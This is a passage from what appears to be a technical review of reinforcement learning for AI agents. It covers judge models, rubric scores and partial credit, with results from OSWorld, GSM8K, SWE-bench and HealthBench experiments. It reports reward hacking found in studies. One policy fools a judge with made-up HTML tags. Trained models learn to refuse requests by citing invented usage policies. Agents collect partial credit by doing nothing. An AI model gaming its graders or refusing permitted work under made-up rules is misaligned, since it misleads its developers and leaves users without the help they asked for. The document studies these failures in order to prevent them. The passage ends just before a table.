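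Judges add expense and delay. A typical OpenWebRL run needed 43,200 verdicts from GPT-4.1, costing about $545. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to replace GPT-4.1 and reported equal performance. Training in OSWorld with SeekJudge initially took 58.5 seconds per round of interaction, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for the judge. Wan and colleagues cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds by starting to judge each run while the agent was still working.

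### What ZeroGUI's gains consist of

Nearly all of ZeroGUI's clear gain on the full OSWorld benchmark depended on practising the benchmark's own test tasks. The agent trained first on invented tasks, then on those test tasks, with the judge's scores but without the official answers. After the first stage alone, its success rate was 18.2%, compared with 17.7% for the untrained model. That difference is smaller than the variation of about a point between repeated tests of the same agent.

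The overall score combines a gain on possible tasks with a loss on impossible ones. Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible by design, and the agent should report that they can't be done. On the possible tasks, success rose from 11.3% to 14.7% after the first stage and 15.8% after the second. Together with the overall scores, these figures imply that the untrained agent recognised about 27 of the 30 impossible tasks and the trained agent only about 21. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives from the judge may have made the agent overconfident. They had already added impossible tasks to the training set to limit the problem.

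They also tested how the judge's errors affect training. They labelled a sample of runs by hand, checked several versions of the judge against those labels, and then trained an agent with each version. The agents were trained and tested on everyday applications such as a browser and an email program.

| Version of the judge | Precision | Recall | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all screenshots and the agent's replies | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
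| Sees all screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Sees all screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

With voting, the model judged each run four times, and the run passed only if all four verdicts were positive. The trained agents' success rose with the judge's precision, not its recall. Showing the judge the agent's own replies helped it find more successes but also led it to accept more false claims, and the resulting agent was the weakest of the three. This agrees with the calculation that false positives do more harm when an agent fails most of its runs, as this one did. The differences are small, though, and OS-Themis's slow progress in OSWorld suggests that a judge can also be too strict.

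### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Developers who can't make a judge more accurate might correct its scores instead. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tried this on macOS, Windows and Linux in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third to estimate how often the judge erred on each operating system.

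The experiments used the backward correction from Cai and colleagues, which divides by J, or one minus the judge's two error rates. On Linux, the judge rejected about 52% of successful runs and passed about 25% of failed ones, so J was only 0.23. The correction therefore turned a pass into a reward of about +3.3 and a fail into a reward of about −1.1.

The experiments used proximal policy optimization, an older method in which a second model predicts the reward, to train UI-TARS agents. One setup had a separate agent for each of the three systems, and another had a single agent for all three.

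| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw scores | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected scores | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw scores | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected scores | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even training on the raw scores helped in every case. On Linux, training with a judge that missed half of all successes still raised the OSWorld success rate by more than ten points. This fits the analysis by Rad and colleagues, in which any positive J is enough for training to help if the judge's errors are random.

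The correction added 5.1 points on average for the separate agents, but the reason is unclear. Each of those agents trained with a single pair of error rates, so the correction turned every pass into one fixed number and every fail into another, and could not change which runs scored higher. It may have helped simply by making the rewards larger, which can alter how far each update moves the policy. With one agent for all three systems, the correction can also offset differences in how the judge treats each system, but the average gain was only 1.6 points.

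Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves, which would make the correction outdated. CUAJudge went from strict to lenient within 75 steps, which shows how quickly error rates can change. In their conclusion, Sumyk and Kosovan also describe raw scores as slightly harmful on OSWorld, which contradicts the large gains in their results.

The experiments compared agents trained on corrected judge scores with agents trained on raw judge scores and with untrained agents, but not with agents trained on rule-based rewards. Rule-based rewards would have required writing a script for each of about 5,000 training tasks, and avoiding that labour is one of the main reasons for using a judge.

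## Training experiments in search, tool use, code and written answers

Judges are easier to compare with other rewards in mathematics, code and simulated environments, because a program can check after training whether the model succeeds. Three studies from 2026 replaced a more mechanical reward with a judge and kept the rest of the training the same. The first trained agents, and the other two trained models that write a single answer without tools. No such program exists for written advice, so studies of it use another judge to grade the trained models, which makes their results harder to trust.

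### Predicting what an action will do

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a training stage in which an agent learns to predict the results of its actions, before it receives any reward for completing tasks. The two test environments are ALFWorld, a household described in text where the agent finds and moves objects, and τ²-bench, which has customer-service tasks in retail, telecoms and air travel.

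In ALFWorld, the agent might consider going to a side table and predict which objects it will see there. An embedding model converts the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. This check uses a neural network, so it isn't programmatic, but the network only measures similarity and doesn't write a verdict.

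The team then replaced the embedding comparison with a judge, Qwen3-235B, that read the prediction and the real result. One version of the judge returned pass or fail, and the other returned a score between 0 and 1. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed after training, according to the environments' own checks.

| Reward for predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.0% | 31.9% |
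| Correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Embedding comparison | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Judge, pass or fail | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |

The judge was given the real result and was far larger than the embedding model, but training on its pass-fail verdicts worked no better than rewarding correct formatting. The team reports that the judge sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited it.

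The policy, as well as the judge, may have contributed to the collapse to 3.6%. The same model fell to 2.9% under the embedding reward when the team trained it without first removing some of the easiest examples, so its training was easy to disrupt. In the τ²-bench experiment, which used a stronger model, the success rate stayed about the same with both judges.

These judges also graded predictions rather than completed tasks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about judging an agent's work. Training on the environment's check of task success raised the ALFWorld score from 13.0% to 81.0%, far more than any reward for predictions did. On τ²-bench, it reached 38.0%, about the same as training with the embedding reward.

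### A judge that already has the answer

Grading should be easier for a judge that knows the correct answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format. They then replaced the correctness reward with a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which saw the problem, the true answer, and the policy's reasoning and response, and gave a score from 1 to 5. In every case, they used a rule to measure accuracy on the test questions.

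| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the smaller model's accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores rose sharply. The model had learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to score wrong answers too highly. A rule that compares the final answer with the answer key gives no credit for these additions.

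The larger model did much worse, ending far below where it started. It was the same size as its judge, while the smaller model was a third of that size, so the larger model may have become too capable for its judge to grade. But the team repeated only the 0.5B experiments, so this single collapse is weak evidence for a trend.

Gradient regularization is the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest, and its length measures how fast. Ordinary training maximises the average reward J (not Youden's index here). The new method maximises

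J − γ × ‖gradient of J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward, where a slight change in the model would lower the score a lot. If two nearly identical answers receive very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong, so the team expects narrow peaks to mark a grader's mistakes. They prove a version of this for continuous actions, but not for text. In the 0.5B experiment, the gradient did grow longer as the hacking began.

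The method adds little time to each step. In the team's experiments on a harder mathematics set, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy on GSM8K, but the judge-trained models still finished 15 and 8 points below models trained on the rule with the same method.

The method also might not help against every mistake. If a judge gives high scores to any confident message about a refund, whether or not it is true, then many different false answers score well and there is no narrow peak for the method to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even encourage a policy to settle on such a broad error, though they did not observe this.

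The rule also had a problem, though a milder one. After step 250 on the harder mathematics set, a policy trained on a rule without a safeguard improved slightly on the easiest questions, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

When a search task has a short answer, developers can similarly either match the agent's answer to the stored one as text or show both to a judge. Text matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, such as the full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but a judge could accept them. Given the GSM8K result, it may be better to show the judge only the agent's final answer, so that the policy has less room to add text that confuses the judge. A judge much larger than the 1.5B model might also be harder to fool.

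### Predicting whether code would pass

A judge can also replace test execution. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a deduction for answers that did not present the code in the required format. In two further experiments, a judge predicted which tests would pass by reading the program and the tests, without running anything. For comparison, the team corrupted real test results at random.

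Each trained model's score comes from running the real tests on 90 other problems. "Best" is the highest score during training, and "last" is the score at the end.

| Training reward | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Real tests, all results reversed in 10% of groups | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Real tests, 10% of individual results reversed | 0.854 | 0.852 |
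| Judge, Qwen3-30B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge, Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy trained with the 30B judge finished 1.5 points below the average for policies trained with real tests, which is close to the usual variation between repeated runs. These programs are short, so a capable model can often work out what they return. Predicting the result of a large software project's test suite would be much harder. A developer who has tests would normally run them, so the experiment is useful mainly for measuring how much a judge's errors harm training.

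With the 4B judge, the policy reached its best score early, at step 39, and then got worse while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of real test passes, but the 4B judge also accepted more failures. The team trained only one policy with each judge. They also measured each judge on its own policy's programs, so part of the difference in precision may come from one policy writing worse code.

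When the team introduced random errors by reversing all the results in 40% of groups, the best score averaged 0.817, compared with 0.704 with the 4B judge. A policy can therefore learn a good deal from a reward that is often wrong at random, but it learned less from the 4B judge, whose mistakes depended on the program.

Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so if this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage becomes

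(1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. At p = 0.2, updates still point the right way on average, with 60% of their usual strength. Late scores at that rate were within one point of training on clean results, although the 95% confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Reversing individual results did more harm at the same 10% rate. Both kinds of error give a J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) of 0.8. But individual reversals change the order of runs within a group, and GRPO learns from that order. J therefore does not capture how a grader's errors are distributed within a group, even when the errors are random.

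Some of the improvement in the table probably came from better formatting. With half of all groups reversed, the rewards contained no useful information about which tests passed, yet the best score still averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. The policy could still learn from the deduction for badly presented code, which was never reversed.

The team also ran a small test on graduate-level science questions, with random errors in the rewards but no judge. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards, and to 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. Each setting had one training run and 198 multiple-choice test questions. Training with clean rewards added only about 12 correct answers, so any damage from errors would be hard to detect.

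### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

The remaining experiments trained models to write single answers, and judges supplied the final scores. The largest comparison is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by the same three researchers and a fourth. They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train small Qwen3 models. The training questions came from HealthBench (medicine) and PRBench (law and finance), which both provide a rubric for every question.

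Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the trained policies as reference judges. The team also measured how often each training judge agreed with them. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on a mix of easier and harder HealthBench questions. J is calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with reference judges | J | HealthBench score |
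|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 67% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.08 | 0.34 |

GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok 4.20. Apart from Qwen3 8B, every judge with agreement between 66% and 86% produced a policy scoring from 0.37 to 0.46, with no clear relationship between agreement and score. These training runs had no controlled repeats, so chance may explain some of the differences.

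Very poor judges harmed training. LFM2 24B has a J close to zero, and the 8-billion-parameter policy barely improved with it. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

Qwen3 8B is the most puzzling judge. Its J is almost the same as Gemma 4 26B's, but the policy trained with it scored 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the policy trained with Gemma. The policy in the table was a copy of Qwen3 8B, but the two smaller policies trained with this judge also got worse, falling from 0.38 to 0.13 and from 0.29 to 0.11, so self-judging doesn't seem to explain the failure. The team could not find the cause. During screening, this judge failed to return a verdict on 8% of the criteria, which may have contributed.

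Agreement may predict so little partly because GRPO cancels any leniency that applies equally to a whole group, as it does with PRO-CUA's judges. The agreement figures also weight all criteria equally, although the reward does not, and they come from a fixed set of answers, while the policy's answers change during training.

### Getting more from the same judge

Changing how one judge reports its verdicts avoids some of the differences that come with comparing separate models. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score each rubric criterion either as true or false or from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

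With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0–10 ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Policies trained on the ratings still scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties, as they did in every setting. With true-or-false marks, a rubric with three equally weighted criteria can give only four different totals, so some of the eight answers must tie. If all of them tie, GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Ratings can separate those answers.

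The benefit was small, though, averaging about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and less with Qwen2.5-3B. Across both judges, ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance.

The order of the judge's output had a more consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with Qwen2.5-3B. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then reach a verdict that fits it. GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it writes its output, which might be why the order mattered less for that judge.

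### What grading costs

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the judges differed far more in price than the policies trained with them differed in quality. The prices are estimated costs of grading one answer to each of 1,000 HealthBench questions.

| Judge | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 |

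A HealthBench training run has about 100 steps, each with 120 questions and eight answers per question, or 96,000 answers in all. At these prices, grading them would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. Claude cost 296 times as much, mostly because of its higher price per token. It also graded one criterion at a time and used about four times as many tokens as Gemma.

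Averaged over all the datasets, the policy trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored 0.010 below the best policy in each comparison, and grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the reference judges. However, the team chose this judge after seeing how well the policies trained with it did. The reference judges were never used to train a policy, so nobody knows whether any of them would have produced a better one.

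A developer has to choose a judge before training, so the team also tried a rule that needs only a screening test. The rule picks the cheapest judge that agrees with a reference judge at least 80% of the time, or the cheapest overall if none does. Policies trained with these judges scored 0.027 below the best on average, and 0.062 below on the mixed HealthBench questions, where they achieved less than half of the available improvement. These results are probably a better guide to what a developer could expect from a cheap judge.

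Judges that reason at length need much more computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), running the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy did.

### High scores for refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues tested whether that extra reasoning makes a judge safer to train against. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. On a fixed set of answers, both kinds of smaller judge agreed with the reference judge about equally well.

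Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well. This difference held even between a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters and a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion.

When the researchers then read the answers, they found that the trained models had learned to refuse the request by claiming that it broke a usage policy, invent a policy to fit the request, and add an assessment explaining why the refusal was appropriate. Such answers would be useless to a user who had asked for a story.

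The trick also worked on a judge outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, a policy based on the small Llama 3.1 8B model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked it above much stronger models, including o4-mini.

The instructions for gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores, which the team had added after seeing such answers in early experiments. Reasoning may have helped the small judges mainly by making them more like gpt-oss-120b, including its weaknesses. The experiments offer some support for this. Reasoning judges worked well only when they had access to the reference judge's reasoning, and non-reasoning judges failed even with rubrics the reference judge had written.

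High scores from a strong judge are therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, and the HealthBench and PRBench results depend on such scores. An invented refusal would probably score lower on these benchmarks, because their rubrics give points for specific content that it leaves out. Two experts also reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on HealthBench criteria and found no errors.

But a policy can exploit a rubric in other ways, which the team did not test for. During training, the average PRBench answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, near the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. Longer answers have more chances to meet each criterion, but people would have to read them to find out whether the advice had improved.

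## Experiments on pass-fail scores and partial credit

A group in which every run fails provides no learning signal under GRPO, even if the grader is perfect. If the policy succeeds with probability p, all n runs in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the results for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Groups where every run fails | Groups where every run passes |
|---|---|---|
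| 0.1% | 99% | 0% |
| 2% | 85% | 0% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% |
| 30% | 6% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% |

At 2% success, only about one group in seven contains a success, so a developer needs about 54 runs to get one useful group. Larger groups help, but even with 64 runs per group, 27% of groups would contain no success. The alternative is partial credit, a score between fail and pass for a run that completes part of the task.

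### Four finer scores for the lamp order

Runs 3 to 8 in the lamp example all fail the database check. If the group had contained only these six runs, the policy would have learned nothing. There are four common ways to tell the runs apart.

The developer splits the check into parts, and the score is the share of parts passed. In this example, the three parts are that the lamp order is marked "cancelled", $60 went to the card, and no other order changed.

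With **milestones**, the developer lists stages on the way to the goal, such as finding the order, cancelling it and refunding the card, and counts how many the agent reached.

**Step scores** grade each action separately. In run 3, the lookup, the question to the customer and the cancellation would earn credit, and only the decision to stop without a refund would lose it.

**A judge's continuous score.** A model reads the run and gives a number between 0 and 1.

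The table applies three of these to the lamp runs. The judge's scores are invented.

| Run | Pass or fail | Share of checks | Milestones | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: cancelled, no refund | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 4: cancelled, refunded to a gift card | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 5: cancelled, refunded $6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 6: cancelled a different order | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 7: made a false promise, called no tool | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
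| 8: repeated one lookup | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

All three finer scores rank the first three runs above the others, so the group now provides a training signal. But scoring by the share of checks passed also gives runs 7 and 8 a third of the marks for leaving other orders alone, although neither run did anything for the customer.

### More tasks with something to learn

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, measured how many tasks partial credit makes usable. Their system generates websites, tasks and code that scores each task using weighted checkpoints. For a newsletter sign-up, the code checks whether the agent performed the required actions, whether the site created a proper record and whether the confirmation appeared. The researchers ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B four times on each of 4,000 tasks and counted the tasks on which the four scores were not all the same.

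With pass-fail scores, 174 tasks met this condition. Partial credit raised the number to 767, or 4.4 times as many. Even with partial credit, about four in five tasks produced identical scores, so the agent would have learned nothing from them.

The count doesn't show that the extra tasks teach anything useful. The team trained an agent with partial credit and raised its OSWorld success rate from 24.5% to 31.4%, but did not report results for a matching agent trained on pass-fail scores. Experiments with software agents include that comparison, and the simplest kind of partial credit failed badly in them.

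### Counting the tests that pass

A software task usually comes with many tests, so the share of tests passed is an obvious form of partial credit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding this share with rewarding only a full pass, for models solving programming problems. Partial credit led to faster learning early on, but by the end it was only slightly ahead when the model had one attempt per problem, and it was behind when the model had many attempts and needed only one to succeed. Models trained with the two rewards solved nearly the same problems, with only 97 training tasks solved under one reward and not the other.

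In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared pass-fail scores with partial credit on agents that fix bugs in existing projects. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,455 tasks, with eight runs per task. Training soon collapsed when the reward was the share of tests passed.

This happens because most tests in these projects cover features that already work and only a few cover the requested fix, so the safest way to score well is to change nothing. Suppose the lamp shop had nine checks that other orders are untouched, plus one for the cancellation and one for the refund. An agent that does nothing passes 9 of 11 checks and scores 0.82. An agent that cancels the order and refunds the card but damages another order, failing all nine, scores 0.18.

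Xu and colleagues found that, among patches in their training data that changed any test result, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for fixing something. Patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages.

Their remedy, CodeLift, reweights the tests for each group of runs. It first merges tests that pass and fail on exactly the same runs, so that nine checks with identical results count as one. It likewise merges runs with identical results. Each remaining test then gets a weight proportional to the share of distinct runs that fail it:

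weight of a test = share of distinct runs that fail it / sum of those shares over all tests

In the table of lamp runs, runs 3 to 5 pass the same checks, as do runs 7 and 8, so there are three distinct results. All three results fail the refund check, two fail the cancellation check and one fails the check on other orders. The failure shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and dividing each by their sum of 2 gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Runs 3 to 5 now score 0.5, while runs 7 and 8 score 0.17 instead of 0.33. If every run had left the other orders alone, that check would have had no weight.

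CodeLift also scores the agent's unfinished work. Whenever the agent pauses to run its own tests, the system saves the code and later scores it in the same way, so the agent can get credit for a good fix that it later breaks. This gives a form of step score without a judge, but it required testing an average of 2.35 extra versions of the code per run.

The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where a fix more often involves several files. An attempt counts as a success only if it passes all the tests.

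| Training reward | Verified | Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| All tests must pass | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Separate shares for new and existing behaviour, averaged | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| CodeLift weights, final code only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift weights, unfinished code also scored | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The third row uses a harmonic mean, which is zero if either share is zero, so an agent that changes nothing usually gets zero reward. This prevented the collapse but didn't beat the pass-fail reward, which CodeLift beat by 3.7 points on Verified and 3.6 on Pro.

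Each of these rewards had only one training run, so CodeLift's lead could be due to luck rather than a better reward. Late in training, the pass-fail agent's score on Verified varied between 30.4% and 35.0% from one checkpoint to the next, a wider range than CodeLift's lead. The lead is more believable because CodeLift also scored higher with another model, Qwen3-Coder, and other training tasks, although its advantage on Pro shrank to between 1 and 1.7 points.

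On average, 75.1% of CodeLift's groups provided a learning signal, compared with 47.9% for the pass-fail reward. But rewarding the raw share of tests passed also gave different scores to many failed runs, and training with that reward collapsed. A count of usable tasks, like the one in InfiniteWeb, is therefore a poor guide to whether training will succeed.

### Milestones on a phone

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used milestones to train agents that operate Android phones. Their method, ADMIRE, uses a language model to list the milestones, so nobody has to write them by hand. When the agent first completes a task, the model reads the run and extracts the main stages, such as "Search button clicked". If the agent later finds a better route, the model revises the list.

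At each step, a small neural network compares a description of the agent's action with the next milestone. If the two are similar enough, the system counts that milestone as reached and moves on to the next, so milestones count only in order.

The milestone reward depends on whether the run succeeded. In a failed run that reached k of K milestones, every step receives a reward of k/K, and the steps that reached a milestone also receive a bonus. In a successful run, only the steps that reached a milestone receive a milestone reward, so that unnecessary actions receive none. The agent also gets the usual reward for completing the task, and the weight of the milestone reward shrinks as training continues.

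Experiments on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks success with rules, compared ADMIRE with a reward for the final outcome alone and with a "process reward", in which a model scores every step.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Final outcome | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

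ADMIRE beat both alternatives with both models. Removing its k/K reward for failed runs hurt performance more than removing any other part tested, which supports giving failures partial credit. On the hardest tasks, the larger model's success rate was 14.3% before training, 9.5% after training on outcomes and 19.0% after training with ADMIRE. These percentages would match 3, 2 and 4 successes in 21 tasks, so they are weak evidence.

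Revising the milestones mattered less. The larger model averaged 52.2% across AndroidWorld and a second benchmark with fixed milestones written by people, and 52.6% with ADMIRE.

Zheng and colleagues call their milestones verifiable, but the matching compares descriptions of actions and doesn't check whether an action had the intended effect. The method also needs one successful run before it can extract milestones, so it has none to reward on a task the agent has never completed. On a task with a 2% success rate, the first success takes about 50 attempts on average, and later failures can then earn credit.

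### Why one developer dropped "partially satisfied"

Judges can give partial credit for almost anything, but they may not agree on how much. When the Chinese developer StepFun trained an agent to write research reports, a judge initially marked each rubric criterion as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). According to StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), strong models disagreed with one another, and with human experts, more often about the middle mark than about the other two.

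StepFun therefore removed the middle mark. Partial success on something the report should do now earns 0, and a partial fault counts as a full one. In the earlier lamp rubric, a refund of $6 instead of $60 might have earned half of the three refund points, but under StepFun's rule it earns none.

The report as a whole still gets partial credit because the reward sums many weighted criteria. StepFun made each mark cruder to make it more reliable, but a rubric with enough criteria can separate most reports. With only three or four criteria, more runs would tie, so finer marks might be worth some loss of accuracy. The earlier results on finer marks were mixed, both for 0–10 rubric ratings and for SeekJudge's continuous score.

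### Keeping the tests and adding hints

A developer can also keep the pass-fail score and help the agent pass more often. If a hint raises the success rate from 2% to 30%, the share of groups with no success drops from 85% to 6%, and failed runs still receive no reward.

Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, used hints to train an agent on 817 software tasks. When an attempt failed the unit tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a hint, which could be a plan, an explanation of the error or a pointer to the right file, and the agent tried again with it. The team then paired successful runs with failed ones and trained the agent on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better run in each pair relative to the worse one. The agent got no hints in the final test.

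Training raised Qwen-2.5-72B from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but most of this gain did not depend on the hints. The same method without them reached 19.8%, and simply imitating runs that passed the tests reached 20.8%. The reported uncertainty on each score is about 3.5 points, larger than either difference. Some of the runs used for training came from Claude, so the agent was learning partly from a stronger model's work.

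These scores are low by current standards. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 44.1% of the same benchmark before any further training, although it used different software for reading and editing code. *FC-SWE* (2026) continues the idea of learning from a second attempt. When its software agent fails, it starts again with its failed patch and the test feedback in its instructions. The team also trained a version that retried without this information, to separate the value of the information from the value of another try.

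### Collecting credit without finishing

Partial credit is risky because an agent may be able to earn it reliably without ever completing the task. Suppose an agent in the lamp shop earns 0.5 for cancelling the order and 0.5 for refunding $60 to the card. It can always earn 0.5 by cancelling at once and stopping. If it instead looks up the payment record before doing both, it succeeds one time in four and otherwise runs out of steps before changing anything, so it earns 0.25 on average.

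The table shows a group with four runs of each strategy.

| Runs | Pass-fail reward | Advantage | Two-part reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that cancel and stop | 0 | −0.38 | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| One full attempt that succeeds | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.89 |
| Three full attempts that run out of steps | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.13 |
| Average of the four full attempts | 0.25 | +0.38 | 0.25 | −0.38 |

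The pass-fail reward favours the full attempt. The two-part reward favours the strategy that never gives the customer her money back.

In this example, the shortcut has the higher expected reward whenever its credit exceeds the full attempt's chance of success. Lowering the credit for cancelling to 0.2 would fix the problem. But if full attempts succeeded only 2% of the time, any credit above 0.02 would favor the shortcut. The incentive to exploit partial credit is therefore strongest on hard tasks, which is where developers most want to use it.

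An agent can collect partial rewards without doing the intended task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a boat-racing game in which an agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a partial reward based on printed messages such as "loaded data", which show how far a program got before it failed. A separate copy of the model inserts the print commands, because the agent in training could otherwise print the messages without doing the work.

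*OpenReward* (2025) applies a stricter safeguard to a model that searches for evidence before judging a long answer, rewarding the searches only if the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much without that condition, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded. The search reward can help compare successful runs, but failed runs earn nothing for their searches, so it can't distinguish between runs in a group where all of them fail.

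### Bicycles without pelicans

The maintainers of OpenEnv, an open-source system for building training environments, ran an experiment that shows what an agent can learn from the easy part of a score. In *Pelican SVG Environment*, a model has to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing SVG, a format that describes shapes in code, without ever seeing its drawing.

The score has two parts. Seven geometric checks, together worth 35%, test for features such as two level wheels of similar size, something joining them and a rider of reasonable proportions. A vision-language judge, worth 65%, first describes the picture without being given the task, then answers yes-or-no questions about the pelican and the bicycle. Before either part runs, code rejects invalid drawings and tricks such as writing "a pelican riding a bicycle" as text.

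The maintainers ran GRPO four times for 80 steps each, three times without the judge. The table gives their results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each trained model made 24 new drawings, and the judge scored all of them, including those from models trained without it.

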